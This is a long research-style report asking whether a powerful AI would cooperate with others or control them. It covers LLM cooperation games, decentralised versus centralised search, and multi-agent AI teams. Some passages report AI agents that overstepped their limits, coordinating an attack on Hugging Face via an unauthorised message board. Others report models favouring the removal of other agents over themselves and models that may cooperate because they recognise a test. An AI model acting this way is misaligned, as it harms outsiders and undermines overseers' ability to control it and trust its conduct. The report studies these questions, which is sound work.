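| Rule | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with records | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
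| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these rules can support full cooperation if players value the future enough, so the differences come from how the models handled them. Reputation worked worst, and it did even worse when players could also see the histories of their partner's earlier partners. This counts against the hope that a powerful AI will treat weak parties well because others are watching.

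Other evidence on reputation is more encouraging. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The models cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent with partners who had a bad one. The partner's behaviour during the game mattered much more. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners but only 18 per cent with those who tried to exploit them. This gives some protection to a partner who can reciprocate good and bad treatment, but the models might treat someone who can't retaliate quite differently.

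In *CoopEval*, the models' most common justification for cooperating was that it served their own interests. The newer models generally gained more from contracts and mediators than GPT-4o did, so ability helped the models cooperate once the rules rewarded cooperation. But Tewolde and colleagues' software enforced every contract, and no player could bribe the mediator or refuse to hand over points it owed.

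### Copies working together

In GovSim, Borah's game and Yadav and colleagues' game, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. A group that saved its lake showed that copies could cooperate with each other, but this is much weaker evidence that they would leave resources for strangers. Groups that mixed different models sometimes did worse, as when o1 took advantage of GPT-4o.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI agents can cooperate well with one another while harming outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. Hundreds of agents pooled their efforts. They would have scored highly on a test that measured only how well they cooperated with one another.

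### What the games can't show

Small changes in wording can greatly change how agents behave. In one of Rehm's experiments, agents voted on a law that would remove them from the group, and their support ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent depending on a single added sentence. Results like these make it hard to say that a model has a fixed willingness to share. An AI that acts for a company will also have instructions, which may be a better guide to its behaviour than experiments run without them.

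Many of these games also appear in models' training data. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), one model identifies its task as a classic scenario often called a "Public Goods Game", although its instructions had not used the name. Li and Shirado didn't tell models in advance that their game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from published research how to play a repeated game. A model that recalls the textbook answer in an experiment may behave quite differently in a real business dispute with the same structure but without the game's name.

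The models may also recognize that they are being tested. Li and Shirado's instructions begin with "You are participating in a study", and even without that sentence, a request to choose between Option A and Option B for points looks like an experiment. A model trying to earn people's trust could cooperate for that reason. Because emptying an imaginary lake hurts nobody, a model indifferent to points might be selfish in the game and generous elsewhere.

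The most important limitation for the question of trade or control is that players usually can't get rid of each other. In GovSim, the other agents produce nothing and only catch fish, so each of them leaves less for the rest. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month without harming the lake, but one agent alone could take 50. GovSim doesn't let agents drive each other away, so an agent that wants as many fish as possible has to share.

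Rehm's game lets agents remove each other, but usually only with a majority vote. Most of the models supported removing other agents more often than removing themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B supported removal laws it had proposed 85 per cent of the time when a preview showed that the law would remove another agent, and 3 per cent when it showed that the law would remove the agent that proposed it. In another version, a single agent could pass laws without a vote, and 6 of 40 groups survived severe scarcity without anyone starving. That agent still had only the powers the game gave it, so it couldn't copy itself to replace the members it exiled, take over the computer running the game or stop the researchers from ending it.

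## Does decentralised search beat a single optimiser?

An AI with nothing to gain from trade might still have a reason to leave others independent if many searchers make discoveries that a single searcher would miss. Most of the evidence for this comes from models of search, and the results depend heavily on the kind of problem.

### Stuck on the nearest hill

These models often treat search as climbing. Each possible solution is a place, its height shows how good it is, and similar solutions lie close together. The climber can see only the next place and never steps down. If seven places in a row have heights of 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9 and 7, a climber who starts at the left goes from 3 to 5 and stops because the next place is lower, so it never reaches the best place, at 9. The place at 5 is a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change can improve. A *rugged landscape* has many local optima.

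Landscapes become rugged when the parts of a solution affect one another. In the *NK landscape*, a standard model, a solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K others. When K is zero, a searcher can settle each choice separately, so 20 tests are enough to find the best of the more than one million combinations of 20 choices. As K rises, improving one choice can make others worse. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) write in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that simple climbers get stuck on local optima when K is about half of N.

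Extra climbers help only if they don't repeat each other's climbs. Suppose a climb from a random start reaches the highest peak 5 per cent of the time. If 30 climbers start at independent random places, they all miss it with probability 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, so at least one reaches it 79 per cent of the time. If all 30 start at the same random place and follow the same rule, they all reach the same peak, and their chance of success is still 5 per cent. Three teams of ten, with one random starting place per team, have a 14 per cent chance.

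The climbers also have to recognise the best result. If they can't compare heights and pick one of their 30 results at random, they get the highest peak only 5 per cent of the time, however independent they were.

This arithmetic doesn't require the climbs to belong to different agents. One machine could make all 30, though whether it could make them different enough is a separate question.

### Selfish patches

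Independent starts are one way to avoid a poor peak. Another is to divide the system into patches, each of which improves its own score and ignores the effect on the rest. Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson (1994) studied this method in *Divide to Coordinate*, using systems with many conflicting constraints. It sometimes produced a better overall result than a procedure that tried to improve the whole system.

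An invented example shows how selfishness could help. Two patches score 5 each, for a total of 10. A change would raise the first patch's score to 6 and cut the second's to 3. A procedure that accepts only improvements in the total rejects this change, because the total would fall to 9. A selfish first patch accepts it because its own score rises. The second patch then adapts and reaches 7, which brings the total to 13, a level the system could reach only after the total had first fallen.

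The second patch's response could equally have ruined the first patch's gain. If there are too many small patches, each keeps upsetting its neighbours and the system may never settle. Kauffman and colleagues found that the best divisions were often close to the point where an orderly system turns chaotic. Macready, Siapas and Kauffman, in *Criticality and Parallelism in Combinatorial Optimization*, found a similar limit when they made local searches more parallel. Solutions improved at first, then got sharply worse until they were no better than those from random search. Their test problems included the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities.

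The patches beat a central procedure that tries to improve the whole at every step. But a central planner willing to accept a temporary loss could also make the first change in the example. The result is therefore better evidence against planning that refuses temporary losses than against central planning in general.

Dividing up a problem can also make the best solution unreachable. For example, a car's old engine and old gearbox might be worth 5 together, a new engine and new gearbox 9, and any mixture only 2, because new parts don't fit old ones. If separate departments control the engine and the gearbox, and each changes its part only when that immediately improves the car, they will keep building the old car. A single designer can change both parts at once. Marengo and Dosi conclude in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*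 that when the parts of a problem depend on each other in complex ways, a decentralised organisation is very unlikely to find the best solution.

So it matters what each searcher controls. Thirty firms that each design a whole car might well find the new combination, since one of them may start near it, but thirty departments that each control one part of the same car probably won't.

### Can variety beat ability?

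The best-known claim for varied groups comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They reported that a team of problem-solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the best individuals.

The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height up to 100. A searcher has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 12. It tries them in a fixed order, moves whenever a step would take it higher, and stops when none of them would. There are 1,320 possible searchers. In a group, the first one climbs until it is stuck, the next continues from there, and the group stops when no member can go higher.

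In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 landscapes. Groups of nine random searchers reached an average height of 94.82, and groups of the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random groups did better 97.6 per cent of the time, but their average height was only about 2 per cent greater.

The best individuals lost because they were too alike. On one landscape, the top nine had only five different step lengths among them, while nine random searchers would have about 11 of the 12 possible lengths on average. When one of the top nine got stuck, the others could rarely find a better solution.

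Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which concerns problem-solvers in general and not the searchers on the ring. Each solver turns a starting solution into one that is at least as good. The main conditions are that

- all solvers agree on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best;
- a solver gains nothing by working on its own result again;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every start;
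- from every solution except the best, at least one solver moves to a different one;
- one solver has a higher average score than any other.

The proof also needs solvers to take turns, as they do on the ring, and an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. Under these conditions, with probability 1, there are numbers N and N₁ such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ out of N solvers drawn at random.

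A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, meets all the conditions. It has four solutions and three solvers, and each of the last three columns gives the solution that a solver reaches from each start:

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
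| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But it gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can go from b to c, and Solver 1 can then go from c to d. A group with both solvers always reaches d, while a thousand copies of Solver 1 that start at a will all stop at b.

### Thompson's critique

Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions.

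Thompson explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws, like 50 randomly chosen solvers, will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best solver at least 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of one solver. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and all the others. Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because employers can't choose from many identical applicants. She also found a counterexample to the published version, which didn't account for equally good solutions. Adding a condition that rules out ties fixes the theorem.

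Thompson had a different objection to the simulation. She thought the random groups did well because they were random, not because they were diverse, since computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve an algorithm. To test this, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group.

Grim and colleagues reply that Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares step lengths position by position, so it treats a searcher with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, those groups did significantly better than random ones because they had more step lengths to try.

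Thompson's objection to the theorem has held up better. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that the proof is valid and depends on diversity, but they call the conclusion a relatively weak existence claim. It shows that suitable numbers of problem solvers exist when groups can be very large, which doesn't tell a manager whom to put in a team of ten. Romaniega goes further and proves a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity, using assumptions that exclude the copies and that he considers more realistic. He still regards diversity as one important factor among others.

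### When skill carries over

The heights of neighbouring points on Hong and Page's ring are unrelated, so a searcher that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" searchers there are just the luckiest, whereas an expert should be good at a whole class of problems.

To make expertise possible, they smoothed the landscape by giving random heights to only some of the points and joining these with straight slopes. When the random points were on average more than four steps apart, the nine best individuals began to beat nine random ones, though again by very little. On these smoother landscapes, a searcher's success on one also helped predict its success on another. Random groups did better again when searchers could have a wider range of step lengths. When the random points were eight steps apart, this happened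 once steps could be as long as 24.

Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half the cases they examined, a random group of ten had all 12 step lengths, so it could try them all. They then added a staircase of rising heights that a searcher could climb only with the right steps. Groups of able searchers beat random groups when the group was small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random groups did slightly better when both numbers were large.

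These results give a powerful AI little reason to avoid working alone. Thompson points out that the most capable method on the ring is to check all 2,000 points, which no team can beat. But checking everything soon becomes impossible as problems get larger. A design with 300 yes-or-no choices has more combinations than the observable universe has atoms, so even an extremely fast AI would have to choose which ones to check, and it could choose badly.

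### How much should searchers talk?

Communication spreads discoveries, but it also encourages everyone to pursue similar solutions. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this on NK landscapes, which are test problems with adjustable complexity. Searchers started with different solutions, made small improvements and copied better solutions from searchers they were connected to. Closely connected teams did best on simple problems, but sparsely connected teams eventually found better solutions to complex ones, because distant members had time to explore different areas before copying one another.

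The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) examined a similar danger in science, where evidence can mislead. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. If five hospitals all rely on the same unlucky trial and abandon the treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each hospital runs its own trial and hears nothing from the others, all five will get a result that bad only about once in 8,000 times.

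But the hospitals must eventually compare results, or some will keep using the worse treatment. Zollman therefore argued for *transient diversity*, meaning variety that lasts long enough for good options to get a fair test and then gives way to agreement. Smaldino and colleagues find this pattern in several families of models. Stubbornness, copying errors and mild distrust of outsiders can all improve a group's final answer by delaying agreement, though they also make the group slower.

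In one model from their review, a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalised group, which uses evidence from both. Compared with a case where nobody is biased, the marginalised group is more likely to reach the truth and the dominant group is less likely to. An AI that dismissed people's discoveries could make the same mistake as the dominant group, but to avoid it, the AI would only need to read their results, which it could do without trading with them.

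Experiments with people support the models only in part. In one game that Smaldino and colleagues describe, players combine ingredients into potions, and a successful potion can become an ingredient in a better one. More than half of the partly connected groups combined separate lines of discovery, while none of the fully connected groups did. But a large experiment on tasks with many local optima found that fully connected groups did best. Further work suggested that this was because players noticed what their neighbours were doing and tried something else to avoid wasting effort. Isolation seems to help searchers who copy too readily, but a clever searcher who can see everyone's work may not need it.

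The best way to arrange a group also depends on whether its members differ in ability or in knowledge. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that mixing people with different abilities worked best. Keeping people with similar knowledge together worked better in the long run, because it preserved more variety across the network.

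### Many, not one

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo apply this research to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They complain that companies, benchmark designers and safety researchers nearly always imagine a single supreme model. They believe major discoveries are more likely to come from teams of AIs that think differently from one another, and they claim three benefits for such teams.

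The first benefit, which they call hypothesis breadth, is that a varied team explores more possibilities, and one member can continue where another is stuck. Their example is the discovery of DNA's structure. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the molecule's shape, and James Watson and Francis Crick used different theoretical tools to work out the double helix from those constraints.

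The second benefit is sustained exploration. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial explanation almost stopped. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a more uniform community might have lost the idea completely.

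Finally, a team can pursue competing aims in parallel. Researchers who follow the evidence cautiously are reliable but rarely make bold leaps, while bold researchers are usually wrong. It is hard for one researcher to be both cautious and bold, but a community can include some of each. When the Wright brothers were working on powered flight, most experts could reasonably doubt that it would succeed soon, because a few people were trying anyway.

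Singer and Garzino Demo think these benefits come from the structure of hard problems rather than from human nature, so they should apply to AIs too. AIs might even gain more, since models with different training don't have the personal quarrels that make diverse human teams difficult to run.

The third benefit seems the most secure because it doesn't rely on Hong and Page. On the first benefit, Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, and Singer co-authored a 2019 paper showing that the result can reverse on smoother landscapes. The historical examples are also all successes. A fair test would include cases in which many rival teams wasted years on bad ideas and a single well-run project would have finished sooner.

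Older experiments on people mostly favour groups, according to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved more reasoning problems than individuals. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. But in a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

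In a short blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme doubts that large societies of AIs will produce a breakthrough. He was responding to an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, but his doubts apply here too. He argues that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and he takes the diminishing returns of academic science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with size. The two may now roughly balance, in which case more agents would get no further than we have. He admits that nobody knows, and he thinks people should stop relying on analogies between AI and human society.

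Holme offers no model or data of his own, so his post is a reason for caution rather than evidence that AI teams will fail. It applies more to the stories about ulcers and aeroplanes than to the argument from independent climbs, which doesn't depend on the climbers being human or resembling a society.

Singer and Garzino Demo also recommend a way to build AI, and one company or one AI could own the whole team. They come closest to arguing for real independence when they discuss hierarchies. A cautious manager might stop a strange project before it produced results, whereas in a looser community the people who believed in it could continue. This is a reason to free some searchers from a manager's veto, but they could still work for a single owner.

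### The price of anarchy

Having no manager can also make everyone worse off. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou gave an example with two roads. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers want to get from one town to another. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 drivers use it and proportionately less if fewer do, so it takes 30 minutes with 500.

Every driver chooses the short road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. The average journey therefore takes 60 minutes. A planner would send 500 drivers along each road. Half would take 60 minutes and half would take 30, for an average of 45. If x is the fraction of drivers on the short road, the average journey in minutes is

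60 × [(1 − x) + x²],

which is lowest when x is one half. Selfish choice costs 60 / 45, or 4/3, as much as the planned optimum. This ratio is the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst outcome in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice, divided by the lowest possible cost.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any road network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when congestion sets in suddenly. If the short road's time depends on x¹⁰ instead of x, the planner can send about 79 per cent of the drivers along it and bring the average journey down to about 17 minutes. Selfish drivers still average 60 minutes, about 3.5 times as long.

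Each driver on the short road delays all the others and has no reason to care. Intelligence doesn't help, since each driver is already making the best choice for themselves. Variety doesn't help either, because the average journey time has only one lowest point, so there is no better one for an unusual driver to discover.

Competition for the same prize may also lead independent owners to search in the same place when they would produce more by splitting up. Two laboratories might face two problems, one worth 90 and the other worth 20. Either laboratory can solve either problem alone, and whoever finishes first gets the whole reward. If both work on the first problem with equal chances of winning, each expects 45, so neither will switch to the problem worth 20. Together they produce 90. A planner would send one laboratory to each problem and get 110.

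The cure doesn't have to be complete control. A toll worth half an hour on the short road would lead selfish drivers to divide themselves evenly, and a reward for solving the neglected problem could separate the laboratories. But somebody has to set the toll, and to do so they need to know how traffic affects journey times. (The cost of gathering such local knowledge is one of the main difficulties of central planning.)

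### Which problems suit many searchers?

When a group makes an estimate, variety often matters more than individual ability, according to studies cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*. If one person guesses that a jar holds 80 sweets and another guesses 120, their average may be closer than either guess. Ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems, since averaging two wrong proofs, for example, doesn't produce a correct one.

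Working independently isn't always best for several able searchers, either. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared groups whose members work separately and keep the best answer with chains in which each person builds on the previous person's answer. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

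Large groups can also struggle when it is hard to show that an answer is right, because they gain little from finding a brilliant plan if they can't tell it from 29 mediocre ones. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems of this sort.

Taken together, the models and experiments suggest the following divisions:

| Feature of the problem | Many searchers do better when | One planner does better when |
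|---|---|---|
| Shape of the landscape | It has many separate peaks | It has one peak, or a known method finds the best one |
| Skill | Success on one problem says little about the next | Skill carries over to similar problems |
| Checking | Anyone can see which answer is best | Good answers are hard to recognise, and the planner judges them better |
| Control of the parts | Each searcher can try a complete solution | Different owners would have to change their parts together |
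| Effects on others | Searchers don't crowd or duplicate each other | Each one's choice imposes large costs on the rest |
| Time | There is time to explore and then compare | A fairly good answer now is worth more than a better one later |

Many projects have both sorts of problem at different stages. In the search for a new vaccine, nobody knows which approach will work, and trials can show which candidate is best, so it makes sense to have many teams. Once a vaccine exists, someone has to divide a limited supply of doses among hospitals. If every hospital orders as many as it can, some will have too many and others will run out. A single planner with good information could do better.

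## Can one optimiser explore as widely as many?

Thirty independent searchers do better than one, but a single owner could run all thirty. An AI could therefore run varied searchers on its own computers and keep everything they found, without needing to leave anyone else independent.

*Exploration* means trying options that look worse now to learn whether they are better. *Internal exploration* is exploration that one controller arranges among its own parts or copies. Can internal exploration replace the exploration that separate people, firms and AIs do for their own reasons?

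Independent agents can offer variety, because they try things that a single planner would not, and information, because each knows things about its surroundings that nobody else does. The effort a central AI would need to collect that local knowledge is part of the effort of running everything. Specialisation isn't a further benefit of independence, because an AI's own copies could specialise too.

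### Random and directed variety

Some kinds of variety are easy to imitate. Evolution gets much of its variety from random mutations, and a computer can make random changes to a design just as well.

Intelligent explorers are harder to replace than random ones. An entrepreneur may spend ten years on an idea that almost everyone else thinks is hopeless. Most of these ideas fail, but people who think about where they are going can get much further from the familiar than random changes would take them. Suppose a discovery requires ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A random searcher succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, while one who chooses correctly four times out of five succeeds about once in nine.

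To imitate the entrepreneur, an AI needs parts that can pursue an idea for a long time against the AI's current judgement, then bring back what they have learned. It must leave them alone long enough to find something new, but if it waits too long, their goals may diverge so far from its own that it is no longer a single optimiser.

Large companies are usually bad at creating start-ups inside themselves, and much of the trouble comes from conflicts of interest. The new business may take customers from the old one, and its founders want a larger share of it than the parent company wants to give them. An AI whose parts all shared its goal would not have these conflicts, though keeping the parts loyal might be difficult. It could still reject good ideas, because they can look bad for years.

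### When the judge is wrong

An AI that runs many searchers has to decide which to support. If it judges them all by one standard, a mistake in that standard affects every search. This is a source of *correlated errors*, mistakes that many searchers share because they think or judge alike.

Suppose an AI's only evaluator wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good ideas. The AI loses those ideas however inventive its searchers are. If it has three such evaluators that make mistakes independently, and any one of them can approve an idea, it loses only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If the three are copies that always agree, it still loses 20 per cent. But independent evaluators also let through more bad ideas. If each wrongly approves 10 per cent of them, the three together approve 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

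A mistaken evaluator may also prevent the AI from discovering the mistake. An AI that was sure stomach acid caused ulcers would fund better measurements of acid and learn very little about bacteria.

An AI that understood this danger could keep evaluators that disagreed about whatever it was unsure of, steer new searches away from paths already explored, and test some ideas at random, including ones it thought were bad. Random testing would eventually catch any mistaken rejection, but it might be very slow. If the AI had rejected 10,000 ideas, one of them wrongly, and retested ten a year in random order, it would take about 500 years on average to reach the good one.

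In theory, an AI could explore perfectly by using probability to work out how much the result of each possible experiment would improve its later decisions, then choosing experiments accordingly. No computer could do this calculation for most real problems. Even if one could, the method would be perfect only relative to the possibilities the AI had considered. For example, an AI that assigned zero probability to bacteria causing ulcers would see no value in testing whether they do.

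Central control has a clear advantage in avoiding duplicated effort. If 30 laboratories each choose at random among 30 approaches, they will try about 19 of them on average. A coordinator can assign one laboratory to each approach. It can also remember which approaches have failed, whereas independent searchers often repeat failures they never heard about. But the coordinator may keep treating an approach as hopeless after another discovery has made it workable.

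A very advanced AI would probably learn to explore well enough by itself. People explore too little partly because they have little time and fairly fixed personalities, while a large AI could follow many paths at once and change how it thought. It could also protect against a shared weakness by means other than variety, just as farmers can spray a field of identical wheat that is vulnerable to a single fungus. This is a judgement about what technology could eventually do, and it is least certain for mistakes that the AI has no reason to suspect.

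### One operator, many searchers

Programmers already build systems that explore in this way. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. A program that practises only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies, as rock-paper-scissors players do when each learns to beat the other's last move. DeepMind instead trained a league of agents. The main agents tried to beat everyone, while exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Older versions stayed in the league as opponents so that the main agents would not forget how to beat them.

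An exploiter could be useful even if it was a poor all-round player. The agents competed, but DeepMind chose their opponents and objectives, and ran the league to produce strong main agents.

Evolutionary programs often protect variety by dividing their candidate solutions among "islands". Candidates compete and combine mostly with others on the same island, and occasionally a good one moves to another. If they moved too often, all the islands would soon look alike. Google DeepMind used islands in AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps a varied set of good programs to change further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

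These systems largely avoid the problem of the mistaken judge because people give them a reliable way to score results. A game of StarCraft has a winner, and a computer can check whether a multiplication method works. A new scientific theory or a plan for the next century is much harder to score.

### A collective built to order

A single designer can also make use of selfish searchers. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) defines a *collective* as a system whose parts each pursue a private score, while a separate "world utility" rates the whole. The designer has to choose private scores that lead the parts to raise the world utility.

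Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2004), in *Improving search algorithms by using intelligent coordinates*, tried this on the problem of packing items into as few bins as possible without overfilling any. Each item had its own learning agent, which chose its bin.

The obvious method is to give every agent the group's score, G, which is minus the number of bins in use. But when many agents move at once, none of them can easily tell whether its own move helped. Wolpert and his co-authors therefore used a score that compares the result with what it would have been without the agent's item:

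gᵢ = G(everyone's choices) − G(everyone's choices, leaving out item i).

They call this the "wonderful life" utility. In the following example, an agent tries two moves in different rounds, while the other agents are also moving their items:

| The agent's move | Bins in use | Bins needed without its item | Group's score | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a bin with room | 14 | 14 | −14 | 0 |
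| Takes an empty bin | 12 | 11 | −12 | −1 |

The empty bin looks like the better choice by the group's score only because the other agents happened to pack better in that round. The agent's own score shows that taking an empty bin wasted a bin. The agent can't change how many bins would be needed if its item were left out, so anything it does to raise its own score raises the group's score by the same amount.

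The search then works as follows:

1. For the first 100 rounds, the agents choose bins at random and record their scores.
2. Each agent uses its records to estimate how good each bin is, giving more weight to recent rounds.
3. It draws a bin at random, with better-looking bins more likely and a preference for staying where it is.
4. The controller combines all the choices into one proposed packing and compares this with the current one.
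5. If the proposal is better, the controller adopts it. If not, it may still adopt it, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The last two steps come from *simulated annealing*, a standard method that accepts some temporary losses to escape local optima. Ordinary simulated annealing uses random changes, while in this version learning agents propose the changes.

In a test with 20 items, simulated annealing used an average of 6.0 bins after 200 rounds. Agents given the wonderful life score used 3.5, even without the controller's check, and the full method used slightly fewer. Agents given the group's score used 7.8.

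Wolpert and colleagues also simulated 100 people choosing music formats. Each person's happiness depended on their own taste, their friends' choices and the price, which fell as a format became more popular. The designed scores produced better results than a crude version of the economist's remedy of charging people for their effects on others.

These agents get some of the advantages of decentralised search, and even of selfishness, without owning anything. But the designer has to know what the whole system is for and how to calculate how well it is doing. If the designer chooses the wrong world utility, none of the agents has any reason to point that out.

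### When do teams of AIs do better?

Teams of language models come closer to the intelligent explorers that an optimiser would need. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. The system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal test. Asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team succeeded by dividing the work, while a single agent searched slowly and failed.

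The team also used far more computing, measured here in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Compared with an ordinary chat, single agents used about four times as many tokens and teams about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It considered most coding a poor fit for teams because less of the work can be done in parallel.

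Agents run by a single operator still duplicated effort. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains.

For a fairer comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total number of steps. They tested four kinds of team with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the others, the agents had a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The table shows each team's score relative to a single agent's:

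| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team had almost no effect on average. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others studied news and operations. They had no such advantage in Minecraft tasks, where a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it.

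Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable result. They used only 20 examples each for the software and command-line tasks, so those figures are rough. Single agents also had 1.6 to 5 times as many successes per token as teams did, depending on the kind of team.

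The teams whose members worked separately did worst on five of the six tasks. This is only weak evidence against independent searches, because the program joined their answers without comparing them to pick the best.

Coordination reduced duplicated work but did not eliminate it. Kim and colleagues estimated the overlap at 41 per cent in teams with a coordinator and 50 per cent in teams that debated, based on how similar the agents' work was. Larger teams also spent a greater share of their effort communicating. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit for AIs building web applications, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

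### One mind or several on the same budget

A single agent has an advantage in principle when it can see all the evidence. In Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the argument starts from the fact that one agent's message to another can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence it is based on. If Y is the answer, C the evidence and M the message, then

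I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with all the evidence would therefore never do worse than one that saw only the messages. Real models can do worse, because they overlook or misread things in long texts.

To test this, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team equal limits on the tokens they could use for thinking. The questions required agents to link several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8 per cent correctly on average, and the best kind of team answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000, their scores were almost equal. Teams did better when the limit was 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, and when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words.

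Teams of agents working in sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as single agents running on the same Gemini model. This wider exploration let them answer 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but they also strayed from the question more often and failed on 124 that the single agent got right.

Copies of one model can still provide useful variety if they work separately and vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of AI teams. In one, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time. A majority vote among five answers from the same model was right 74.7 per cent of the time, but five copies that debated were right only 71.5 per cent of the time.

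Across the nine studies, teams whose members communicated scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below voting or other methods on a comparable budget. Six of them were designed to check optimistic claims, so the average doesn't represent research on AI teams as a whole. It also includes results from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

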